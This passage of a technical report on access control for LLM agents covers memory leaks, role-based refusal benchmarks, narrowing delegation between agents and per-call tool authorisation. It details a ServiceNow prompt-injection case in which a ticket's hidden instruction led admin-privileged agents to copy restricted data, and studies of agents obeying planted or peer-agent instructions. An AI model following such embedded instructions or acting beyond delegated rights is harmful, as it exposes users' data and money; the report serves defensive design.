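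*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers controls that do not depend on the model's behaviour. It reports MemLeak, an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues in which a shared memory returned other users' entries. Separating the store by user, filtering by recorded owner, or checking the owner of each returned entry could each block the leak. It is safest to keep passwords and tokens out of memory. The runtime can fetch the signed-in user's credential when a tool needs it, without showing it to the model.

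### Telling the model the rules

All these filters take work, so a developer may prefer to give the model every document, state the user's role in the prompt and ask the model to withhold what that role isn't allowed to see. OrgAccess, a synthetic benchmark from 2025, tests how well models follow such rules across company hierarchies and permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports that even GPT-4.1 struggled with the benchmark when several rules applied together.

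Klisura and colleagues built their own test from Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions about databases, and gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to very little. The model had to write a query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. In some setups, a model then checked the finished query against the rules. In others, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct decisions from Spider. The table shows the share of forbidden requests that each setup let through, calculated from the published refusal scores.

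| Setup | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, rules in the prompt | 29% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a checking step | 14% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, rules in the prompt | 44% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, with a checking step | 16% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 7% | 19% |

Fine-tuning worked best on the kind of data the model had trained on. It worked less well on BIRD, where about 44% of the fine-tuned model's refusals were for requests the role allowed. Long policies made every approach less reliable. With the checking step, GPT-4o-mini's score for correct refusals on BIRD fell from 0.90 under short policies to 0.69 under long ones.

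These models are small and old by today's standards, but tests published in 2026 still find failures. Fei and colleagues built a benchmark of 21,502 questions with roles attached, covering 53 databases. Many systems that wrote good queries with full access often broke the rules when a role restricted them, especially those built on open-weight models. Some models correctly reasoned that a request was forbidden and then wrote the query anyway.

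Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested 12 models on office tasks where the company's records and policies determine whether a request is permitted, and rated 88.0% of the results safe. In a smaller study of six models, the agents carried out restricted actions in 3.5% of cases when the records showed that permission was absent, and in 10.3% when the evidence was missing. Most of the failures with missing evidence came from four privacy tasks, and the difference was much smaller in the other tasks. Still, real companies' records are often incomplete, and an agent that can't confirm a permission should stop.

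Even a much better score would not amount to enforcement, because a person can ask more than once. If a forbidden request gets through with probability *q* and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, the fine-tuned model's rate on Spider, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 52%. At 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a model may refuse the same wording every time. However, an attacker can change the wording and keep whatever works, while benchmarks mostly measure ordinary questions. A database that checks the user's rights rejects a forbidden query regardless of how the user phrased the request.

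Telling the model the rules is still useful. Fei and colleagues describe a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee. The obvious query reads employee records that the analyst's role does not cover, so the database returns an error. A model given the rules could explain the refusal or suggest a question that the permitted data can answer. Fei and colleagues therefore want the database to keep enforcing permissions, and their benchmark measures how helpful the model is within those limits. Actions such as refunds likewise need a check outside the model.

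### Models trained for access groups

Fine-tuning a model on company documents creates another kind of copy, because the documents influence the model's weights. Those weights have no rows or passages to filter. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read everything in its training data. Under this rule, if a company trains one adapter on support tickets and personnel files, Ana can't use it even for questions about tickets, because she isn't allowed to read the personnel files.

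Training a separate adapter for each access group avoids this. *Permissioned LLMs* tests such adapters on five public datasets and proposes measures of how well they keep the groups' data separate. One measure uses attacks that try to detect whether a given text was in the training data. *DOMBA* (2024) instead trains two models on documents from different access levels and combines their predictions. This limits the probability of text that is likely under only one model, so a secret learned by only one model is less likely to appear in the output.

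The system also has to choose the right adapter for each user. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a key in the prompt determines which adapter is used. In tests on several models and datasets, including the Enron emails, much less personal information leaked when the key was missing or wrong. However, the method does not control what an adapter has learned, so a valid key still gives access to anything sensitive in that adapter's training data. Users can also pass a key on to others. A runtime that selects the adapter from the signed-in user's session would avoid the problem of shared keys.

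Separate adapters are harder to keep up to date than an index. When Ana's group loses access to a folder, the retrieval system can immediately stop returning passages from it, but an adapter trained on the folder still contains information from it. The company then has to withdraw the adapter or train a new one without those documents. Filtered retrieval is therefore better for documents whose permissions change often.

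## Limiting what one agent can ask of another

Filters on an index or database don't help if an agent can get the same data by asking a second agent with wider permissions. Many systems depend on requests between agents. An *orchestrator* agent splits a task into parts and hands each to a more specialised agent, which may hand some of its work to a third.

### How one agent calls another

Products differ, but a call usually goes through these steps:

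1. *Discovery.* The orchestrator gets a list of agents it may call, with a description of what each can do. A developer may have fixed the list, or the platform may compile it from the agents it is running.
2. *Selection.* A model compares the descriptions with the task and picks an agent.
3. *Request.* The orchestrator's model writes an instruction, usually in ordinary language, and the runtime sends it with some context, such as the conversation so far or a document.
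4. *Credential.* The call may include an access token. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes agents that accept calls this way, as any other protected service would. Without a token for the task, the second agent works under its own service account or under the session of whoever started the conversation.

The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for calls between agents, covers authentication and coarse scopes, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A coarse scope might let the orchestrator use a refund agent without limiting refunds to one order.

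A token or signature can prove which agent sent a request, but not whose instruction prompted it. Suppose Ana asks the support agent to summarise a ticket, and the ticket contains an instruction to look up another customer's address. If the support agent follows that instruction, it sends a second agent the same request it would have sent if Ana had asked for the address, so the second agent can't determine from the message whether the instruction came from Ana or the ticket.

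The second agent's model is unlikely to catch the problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it.

### A ticket that recruited a second agent

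In November 2025, AppOmni published a study of how this can happen on ServiceNow's platform. Aaron Costello, who also found the chatbot flaw CVE-2025-12420, showed that a user with few rights could, without impersonating anyone, obtain a restricted ticket through two agents an administrator was using.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can call each other even if no developer has placed them in the same workflow. A component called the AiA ReAct Engine manages the task, and another, the Orchestrator, looks for the most suitable agent when the engine needs one. According to Costello, most users and even administrators don't know that these components exist. Three defaults made the calls possible:

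- Both language models that a customer could choose for conversations, ServiceNow's own and one from Azure OpenAI, supported agent discovery.
- The platform put all agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, and agents in a team could call each other.
- It marked each agent as discoverable when somebody published it.

For his test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorised incident tickets. The other could read, create and update records in any table derived from the platform's general task table, which includes tickets.

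He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the agents followed the instruction. The user then opened his own ticket and found the restricted text there.

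Every permission check could succeed because the agents ran with the rights of the person who started the interaction, in this case the administrator. This is ServiceNow's default, and it let whoever had written the ticket use the administrator's rights. A task policy limited to the new ticket would have blocked access to the restricted one. The rule that everyone who can see an answer must have the right to read its sources would also have blocked it, because the update showed the text to a user without that right.

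Other tests had more serious results. Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to a malicious user, and on an installation with outgoing email, he could send records to an outside address.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, and Costello gives no technical explanation for why it failed. One plausible reason is that a filter has to judge from the text whether an instruction is malicious, and copying information between tickets is ordinary office work. Whether the request was legitimate depended on who wrote it and what that person was allowed to read, which can't be determined from the text.

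Costello reports no success rate, so the study doesn't show how often the filter fails. AppOmni (2025) announced its product for securing ServiceNow's agents that same month, on 19 November. An administrator can still check the three defaults without relying on the company's account.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks of these configurations more clearly, as The Hacker News also reported. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* adds that ServiceNow would make no changes, but The Hacker News, its stated source, does not report this.

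ServiceNow's position has some merit. Customers want agents that can find help for a task, and each agent did the kind of work it was designed to do. But this also shows the limit of the company's general assurance about its controls. ServiceNow compares them to "role-based access control (RBAC) for our agentic AI workforce" that restricts each agent to the data and systems it is meant to handle. The record agent was meant to handle tickets, but its role had no rule about who could make it do so, and a customer who never chose the defaults had no reason to write one.

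### Settings to choose, and their cost

AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, supervising the execution of powerful tools, and preventing overrides of that supervision. An administrator can also turn off discovery for individual agents. Each of these settings reduces automation somewhat.

| Setting | Effect on the ticket attack | Lost automation |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent discoverable only if others need it | The Orchestrator can't find the record agent | Developers must build a fixed workflow for any combination that is still useful |
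| Give each duty its own team | The ticket reader can call only agents with the same duty | A person has to pass on requests that span two duties |
| Supervise tools that change records or send email | The administrator sees the change before it happens | Work waits until somebody approves it |
| Keep the autonomous override off | Supervised tools stay supervised | An agent with both kinds of tool still stops for approval |

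Teams are a good place to start because they add no overhead to each request. The administrator should look for any team in which one agent reads text from outsiders and another can change records, send messages or assign roles. Splitting the team doesn't help if the agent that reads outside text can also do any of these things itself. The administrator should also recheck a team whenever somebody deploys an agent to its channel, because the platform adds that agent to the team.

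Supervision takes more staff time. If an agent updates 300 tickets a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, staff spend 100 minutes a day on approvals, and some will start approving updates without reading them. The shop could avoid most of these approvals by giving the agent a tool that can only set a ticket's category and letting that tool run unsupervised. The general tool for editing records would still require approval.

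AppOmni writes that these attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously. This claim assumes that the administrator reads each proposed change and notices when text from one ticket is about to appear in another. Under the IETF draft, the agent must also obtain a matching grant from the authorisation server before it acts, so a click in the agent's own window is not enough.

The override is a system property named *sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override*. When it is true, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those marked as supervised. The default is false, but an administrator should still check it, because a colleague may have changed it to speed up a slow workflow.

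The attack also depended on an administrator starting the agent. Categorising tickets doesn't require an administrator's rights, so staff can do it from an ordinary support account. Those who are also administrators only have to switch accounts.

### Rights that shrink at every hand-over

Settings like these determine which agents may talk to each other, and a further control limits what a request can achieve. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes *full* delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without constraints, from *scoped* delegation, which covers only some of that person's actions or resources, and *conditional* delegation, which applies only in stated circumstances. The administrator in Costello's test had in effect delegated fully to both agents.

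*Narrowing delegation*, which the technical literature calls attenuation, applies the scoped kind at every step. Each hand-over carries three things: a set of rights no larger than the caller's, an expiry time no later than the caller's, and the identity of the original requester. For the hand-over to agent *i*, let $R_i$ be the permissions in that agent's role and $Q_i$ those the subtask needs. Then

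$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap R_i \cap Q_i, \qquad e_i \le e_{i-1}, \qquad u_i = u_0,$$

where *S* is the set of rights handed over, *e* the expiry time and *u* the requester.

The subset rule allows equality, so a chain that starts with all of an administrator's rights and copies them at every step would satisfy it. The protection therefore depends heavily on $S_1$, the first set of rights the user's application gives the orchestrator.

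### A three-agent example

Carla supervises the support desk and asks an orchestrator to categorise the morning's new tickets. The orchestrator gives ticket 2041 to a triage agent, which reads it and decides on a category. The triage agent then asks a record agent to enter the category in the ticket system.

With full inheritance, all three agents receive all seven of Carla's permissions. With narrowing, they receive only those marked "yes".

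| Permission | Carla | Orchestrator | Triage agent | Record agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the category of ticket 2041 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read ticket 2041 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Read the other new tickets | yes | yes | no | no |
| Set the categories of the other new tickets | yes | yes | no | no |
| Edit ticket descriptions | yes | no | no | no |
| Issue refunds | yes | no | no | no |
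| Send email to outsiders | yes | no | no | no |

Narrowing cuts the agents' combined permissions to seven, from 21 under full inheritance. Expiry times also get shorter with each delegation. The orchestrator's rights might last an hour, the triage agent's five minutes and the record agent's one minute.

Suppose ticket 2041 contains an instruction to copy another customer's ticket into its description. Under full inheritance, the triage agent passes the instruction on, the record agent reads the other ticket and edits the description, and the ticket system allows both because Carla may do both. With narrowing, the triage agent can still send the same request, but the record agent's rights cover only the category of ticket 2041, so the ticket system refuses. The attacker can at most cause the record agent to set the wrong category, perhaps one that moves the ticket up the queue.

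This works only if the ticket system checks the rights that came with the request. If the record agent calls it with its own service account, the narrowed rights have no effect and the agent is a confused deputy again.

The example also has a weakness in that the triage agent only reads and decides, yet must hold the right to set a category in order to pass it on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent with a summarising subtask should not inherit write access. The shop could have the triage agent return its answer to the orchestrator, which would then call the record agent. The triage agent would need only the right to read ticket 2041.

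Agents' answers can also carry injected text to the orchestrator, which has more rights than the agents below it. Having the triage agent return one category from a fixed list is safer than having it return a paragraph that the orchestrator's model has to interpret.

The application has to fix $Q_i$, like the task set *T(t)*, before a model reads the ticket. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that some systems rely on a model to select the scope, and cryptography can only stop later agents from expanding it. Fixed rules for each type of subtask are less flexible but don't change with the ticket's wording.

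### How a token can enforce narrowing

OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of agents in the *act* claim. But *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) points out that the receiving service considers only the current agent when making its decision. The earlier names are a history for auditors. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the claim records who took part but not the limits that applied at each step, so the service can't tell whether an agent widened them.

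Asor proposes a token for each hand-over, which the caller can create without contacting an authorisation server. The last agent presents the whole series, and the ticket system would check it as follows, refusing the request at the first failure:

1. Verify every signature, starting from a root key that the company trusts.
2. Check that each token contains a *hash*, a digital fingerprint, of the one before it. This prevents an agent from attaching its token to a broader one from another task.
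3. Check that the chain is no longer than the first token permits. Asor suggests a low maximum, such as five.
4. Check that each token's rights, limits and expiry time fall within those of the previous token. If the caller's token caps refunds at 50 and the next one has no cap, the check fails, because a missing limit means no limit.
5. Make the presenting agent prove that it holds the private key tied to the last token.
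6. Look for revoked tokens in a list that the system may have stored earlier.
7. Compare the proposed action with the last token.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a similar design that can restrict the values given to a tool. The record agent's token could name the category tool, ticket 2041 and the list of valid categories.

Creating a narrower token doesn't cancel the broader one. When Niyikiza requested comments on a mailing list, Neil (2026) asked what would stop an agent from replaying a token from higher up the chain. Both drafts tie a token to its holder's key, so the record agent could not use the orchestrator's token at the ticket system without also stealing that key. The orchestrator keeps all its rights until its token expires.

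Revocation is harder. Niyikiza leaves it out of the draft and recommends short lifetimes instead. Asor's stored list may be out of date, so the ticket system could accept a revoked token. *AgentCap* (2026) checks revocation at every step without reusing earlier results. It also requires an explicit rule for each type of agent that may delegate to another type, which would serve much the same purpose as ServiceNow's teams. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers whether signs that one agent is compromised should restrict the agents below it even before anyone revokes a credential.

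Narrowing also doesn't limit how often an agent uses a right. Suppose the orchestrator may refund up to 100 in total and gives two agents a token for 100 each. Both tokens pass the subset check, yet together the agents can pay out 200. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that tokens created offline can't determine which agent may spend the remaining budget. The payment service therefore needs to keep a running balance.

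### Standards and tests in 2026

There is no finished standard yet for narrowing delegation between agents. According to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the OAuth working group received a new charter in June that explicitly covers agents acting for users, and several dozen individual drafts now deal with some part of agent identity or delegation. The proposals from Asor, Niyikiza, and Liu and colleagues are all individual drafts. Asor and Niyikiza each work for a company in the field, and Asor intends their two designs to converge. Liu and colleagues would let the authorisation server pause a hand-over to get the user's consent, for example when an agent calls an unfamiliar agent, but their draft covers only linear chains.

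One general document, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (*AI-Auth*; Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has gone further. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identities of software across several systems, had adopted the draft by September. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing at each step as an intuition that a few early proposals share, and cautions against reading it as a consensus. According to the paper, it is still an open problem how to state a task's scope precisely enough for a machine and clearly enough for the user who has to approve it.

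Tests are scarce too. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) built a system in which software outside the model computes the narrower scope at each hand-over. The system also passes down a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then emailing outsiders. Later steps can add to the list but not remove anything from it. In 99 test chains with two to eight hand-overs, the system correctly allowed 23 and correctly blocked the other 76. Muruaga wrote both the program and the tests, so the result shows that the code follows its rules, but not whether those rules suit a real company's work.

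He also tested the system on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks that includes prompt injections. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. These tasks had no chains of agents, and the system applied several other checks at the same time, so the effect of narrowing alone is unknown.

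A company whose agents all run on its own systems doesn't have to wait for the new tokens. It can require a token exchange at every hand-over and configure the authorisation server to refuse any scope wider than the caller's. Asor acknowledges that the new tokens' built-in checks are redundant where a server takes part in every step. However, each hand-over then requires a request to the server, and the chain stops if the server is down. Tokens that agents can narrow themselves become more useful when the chain crosses into another organisation, which may not share an authorisation server with the first. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points to two existing formats that allow this narrowing, Macaroons and Biscuits. According to Asor, every service that checks a Macaroon also holds the secret needed to create one, which makes Macaroons a poor choice for a service outside the company.

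## Authorising each action before it runs

A role can allow an agent to issue refunds, but it can't specify whether the agent may refund a particular amount to a particular card. The software that runs the tool has to check the values in the call before running it.

### Choosing tools and checking calls

*Capability gating* determines in advance which tools an agent gets. *Per-call authorisation* checks whether each proposed call may run, given its actual values. Many developers rely on a third control, the tool's *schema*, which lists the values the tool expects and their types. A schema can reject a refund with no amount, but it will accept a refund to a stranger's card, because that card number is as well formed as the customer's.

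In his June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic took fixed versions of the public code of three agent frameworks and traced what each does between the model's proposal and the tool's execution:

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the values, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback is not a dependable way to stop it.
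- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on the model's values. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and nobody gets a security alert.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit limits which actions the agent may take and works within a restricted key. It then forwards the amount, currency and customer as the model wrote them.

All three therefore restrict access to tools but leave developers to check values. The audit covered only public code, so it would have missed any further checks on Stripe's remote server.

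The gap matters because models can be induced to propose unauthorised calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The test used one researcher's collection of attacks, but a company choosing a cheap model for a busy support queue should not assume that it will resist such instructions.

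### ScopeGate, check by check

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. No model takes part in its decisions. It checks each proposed call in a fixed order:

1. *Tool scope.* The policy must list the tool. A misspelled or newly discovered tool fails here.
2. *Permitted values.* Where the policy restricts a value, such as a destination account, the proposed value must be on the list.
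3. *Money ceiling.* The amount must be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
4. *Protection against repeats.* A call that changes something must come with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a second copy of the same request. The key comes from the application, not the model.
5. *Default denial.* ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every check, and treats an error in the checking as a refusal.

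Suppose Carla, who supervises the support desk, asks the agent to handle the ticket about the broken lamp, which cost 40. When the session opens, the application looks up the order and writes the policy, which allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase, up to 40. The ticket contains hidden instructions to send the money to a different card.

| Check | 40 to the card that paid | 40 to the other card |
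|---|---|---|
| Tool scope | passes | passes |
| Permitted values | passes | fails |
| Money ceiling | passes | not reached |
| Protection against repeats | passes | not reached |
| Result | the refund runs | refused |

The application must look up the order because no single list would suit every ticket. A general refund limit of 100 would have allowed a refund of 100 for a lamp that cost 40. In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, the list held one merchant account. An unauthorised change of payout account went through under LangChain's defaults, but ScopeGate blocked the same call.

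None of 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate succeeded, including those that used look-alike characters, wrong data types and odd amounts. In a second test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

The tests were small and used mocked payments, and one author designed both the tests and the control. Ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate reliably how often ScopeGate would obstruct ordinary work, because a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still let all ten through about 6% of the time.

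ScopeGate's published algorithm tests only whether an idempotency key is present, so the payment service must still check whether the key has been used before. ScopeGate also evaluates each call separately, so, like narrowed delegation, it doesn't limit the total that an agent pays out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on totals among the main unsolved problems in current systems.

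ScopeGate has an advantage over methods that detect malicious text because its decision doesn't depend on why the model proposed a call. It blocks a payout to an unlisted account whether the cause is an injected instruction, a mistake or a backdoor trained into the model. But it controls only tool calls, so the model can still disclose a secret in its written answer.

### SEAgent and the path behind a call

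Some harmful calls contain no suspicious value. An agent that emails a customer's medical history to a colleague may be using a permitted address, but the call is wrong because of the data the agent read beforehand. SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, therefore examines how information reached the call. This approach follows from their broad definition of escalation, which treats any action beyond what the user's task needs as a violation.

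For each request, SEAgent builds a graph that starts with the user and the first agent. A tool call adds an edge from the agent to the tool, and the result adds an edge back to the agent. Searches of a document database and messages between agents also add edges. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against a set of rules about the attributes of whatever lies on the path.

Tools have five attributes: what they act on (local, external or physical), whether they read, write or execute, how sensitive the operation is, whether their output is trusted or unfiltered, and whether it contains personal data. Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for their tests:

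- After a tool has returned unfiltered external content, the agent may not write or execute anything of moderate or high sensitivity.
- After reading highly sensitive personal data, it may not send email.
- After retrieving text from an unfiltered database, it may use only tools of low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may not use a more sensitive tool, either directly or by asking another agent.

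The rules need no list of accounts or recipients. However, the first rule can't separate correct refunds from fraudulent ones at the support desk, because every refund there begins with a ticket that a customer wrote. SEAgent blocks both the correct lamp refund and the fraudulent one if the shop labels tickets as external and unfiltered, and neither if it labels them trusted. The shop could have SEAgent ask a person instead, or add a condition on the card number, which the rule language allows. Ji and colleagues mostly avoid conditions on values because attackers can manipulate them. An attacker can manipulate the value the model proposes, but ScopeGate shows that the attacker still can't change the list that value has to match.

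SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so a new kind of attack or a mislabelled tool gets through until somebody notices.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another public collection of agent tasks with planted instructions. A language model labelled the tools and people corrected the labels. SEAgent blocked every attack in both collections. Without it, 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, as did between 7% and 80% of the InjecAgent attacks, depending on the category. The researchers found no large benchmark for attacks that pass from one agent to another, so they relied on a case study in which SEAgent stopped an untrusted browser agent from getting a door unlocked.

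Ji and colleagues measured false positives on 214 tasks from API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both of which used three or more tools. In each, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but seems unwise because almost anyone can edit the site. The attacks were tested on different tasks, so the low false-positive rate may not hold for agents that must act on text from outsiders.

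The rule checks take less than six milliseconds on average. SEAgent's memory component, which decides what an agent may carry over from earlier requests, takes longer. In API-Bank's original format, it raised the time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds, and the share of correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. In longer conversations among several agents, the models processed about a third less text with the component. The researchers ran that test without labels or rules, so it did not measure false alarms among cooperating agents.

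### Smaller scopes and rules written by a model

Someone has to write ScopeGate's lists and SEAgent's labels. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by using the existing OAuth scopes of services such as Gmail and Slack as its limits. The agent submits its planned calls, and MiniScope computes the smallest set of scopes that covers them. It asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have, then checks each call against the approved scopes. The agent never holds the user's real credentials.

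The computation is an optimisation problem. Let $x_s$ be 1 if the set includes scope *s* and 0 otherwise, let $S_i$ be the scopes that would permit call *i*, and let *c(s)* be the number of operations that *s* permits. MiniScope solves

$$\min \sum_s c(s)\,x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in S_i} x_s \ge 1 \;\text{ for every call } i.$$

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can produce a worse overall set, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, an application can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way. The cost function weights every operation equally, so it ranks a scope with five operations, including deletion, as smaller than one with six read-only operations. Developers can substitute a cost function that reflects harm. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope does not address whether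 the best set is unique. If two sets tie, the cost function provides no basis for choosing between them.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, although 32 would have been enough for its advertised read-only features. The companies may have changed the connectors since December 2025, but an administrator can make the same comparison before approving one.

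MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. It works at the level of scopes, though, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop an attack that changes a value within an approved scope. For example, if a user has approved sending email, an attack could change the recipient, because the approval covers every recipient.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the values passed in each tool call, and has a model write the rules. It blocks every call that no rule allows. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule so that the agent can message only her.

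An injected instruction could cause the model to write a rule that helps the attacker. Progent therefore passes each proposed rule change to a *solver*, a program that can prove whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, and any expansion needs approval. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of the rule changes needed approval. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

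### How much each defence leaves open

A low rate of successful attacks can make a defence look better than it is, because an attack also fails when the model ignores it. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead tested defences directly on calls that the agent might never propose. They took AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks, generated calls that each task did not need, and recorded which of these calls each defence would have allowed.

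Their measure, *leakage*, weights these calls by harm. For the set *N* of unneeded calls, with weight *w(c)* for call *c*,

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_{c \in N,\; c \text{ allowed}} w(c)}{\sum_{c \in N} w(c)}.$$

An unnecessary account balance check has weight 1, and an irreversible payment to a stranger has weight 27. If these were the only two unnecessary calls, a defence that allowed only the balance check would leak 1/28, or about 4%, and one that allowed only the payment would leak 27/28, or about 96%.

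The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules or judging the calls. The first and last rows are included for comparison and aren't products. "Attacks allowed" counts the AgentDojo attacks that the defence would have let through if the agent had attempted them. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed.

| Defence | Leakage | Attacks allowed | Tasks completed |
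|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool names the task needs | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | not measured |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | −3.4 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 |
| Only the exact values the task needs | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | not measured |

Sharma and colleagues fitted a list of allowed tool names to each task, but this still left 99 attacks open. Giving an agent one set of tools for all its work, as a role usually would, would leave at least as many open. Checking exact values left only one open, but the researchers derived those values from the benchmark's own solutions, which an operator would not have for real tasks.

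The four defences in the middle of the table have overlapping margins of error, so their order means little. They differ far more in how many tasks they let agents complete. Agents completed 88% of tasks under Progent and 51% under AC4A, which has a model write one policy for each task, although the two defences leaked about the same amount. Progent's leakage was only 3.4% when the researchers counted every step of a task, since its rules get tighter as the agent learns more.

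One AgentDojo task shows how the defences go wrong. The agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct payment but would also have allowed a payment of 0.01. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, refused even the correct payment because the amount depended on a file that an attacker could have altered. Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call against the user's request, got this task right.

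Sharma and colleagues did not test ScopeGate, SEAgent or MiniScope, so the evidence for those three still comes from their developers.

### Whether roles are enough

Administrators already know how to assign roles, auditors can review them, and removing somebody from a role takes effect everywhere that uses it. Roles can also handle the refund problem without a new policy system if a developer replaces the general refund tool with one that takes only an order number and reads the card and the price from the order database. The model then can't enter the wrong card number, and the shop only has to control permission to use the tool and check that the order belongs to the ticket.

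This works when the task is predictable enough to build into a tool. Otherwise, a company that relies on roles has to create more of them. For example, a shop with 20,000 customers and four refund limits would need 80,000 roles to cover every combination. A role also cannot take account of the reason for a call. Siu and colleagues give the example of deleting a certain file, which may be routine cleaning when the user asks for it and sabotage when the instruction comes from a web page, but the agent's role is the same in both cases.

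Zhu and colleagues argue that writing finer policies takes expertise, and that rules written in advance often don't fit what an agent turns out to need. Slack alone offers 247 operations, and each rule that restricts values needs a reliable source for the permitted ones. Gaps in the rules may also go unnoticed, especially in systems that allow actions by default, such as SEAgent. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language with a mathematically checked enforcement program, concedes that the program can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down.

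In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes that an agent's role set its maximum permissions, that the current task narrow them, and that further rules forbid dangerous combinations. He argues that an agent with fixed credentials has access to every tool its role might ever need, and that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

The combination seems right, but a company doesn't have to apply it equally to every call. Ajar's harm weights support writing value rules first for irreversible calls that affect money or other people. An agent's internal searches can still rely on its role and the database's own filters. A shop may need five or ten rules, which one person can keep up to date.

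### Keeping the policy away from the model

Suppose the support agent may also edit customer records, and the refund policy allows refunds to the card stored in the customer's record. An injected instruction could have the agent replace the stored card and then request a refund to the new one. The refund request would pass the check because the agent had changed the value the check relies on.

Mellafe Zuvic requires that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation and that nothing in it come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. If an agent writes or expands its own limits, the check is circular, because whatever corrupted the call could also have corrupted the limit. The rule applies to the lists of accounts as well as the policy file, and it prohibits policies that a model drafted before the agent started work.

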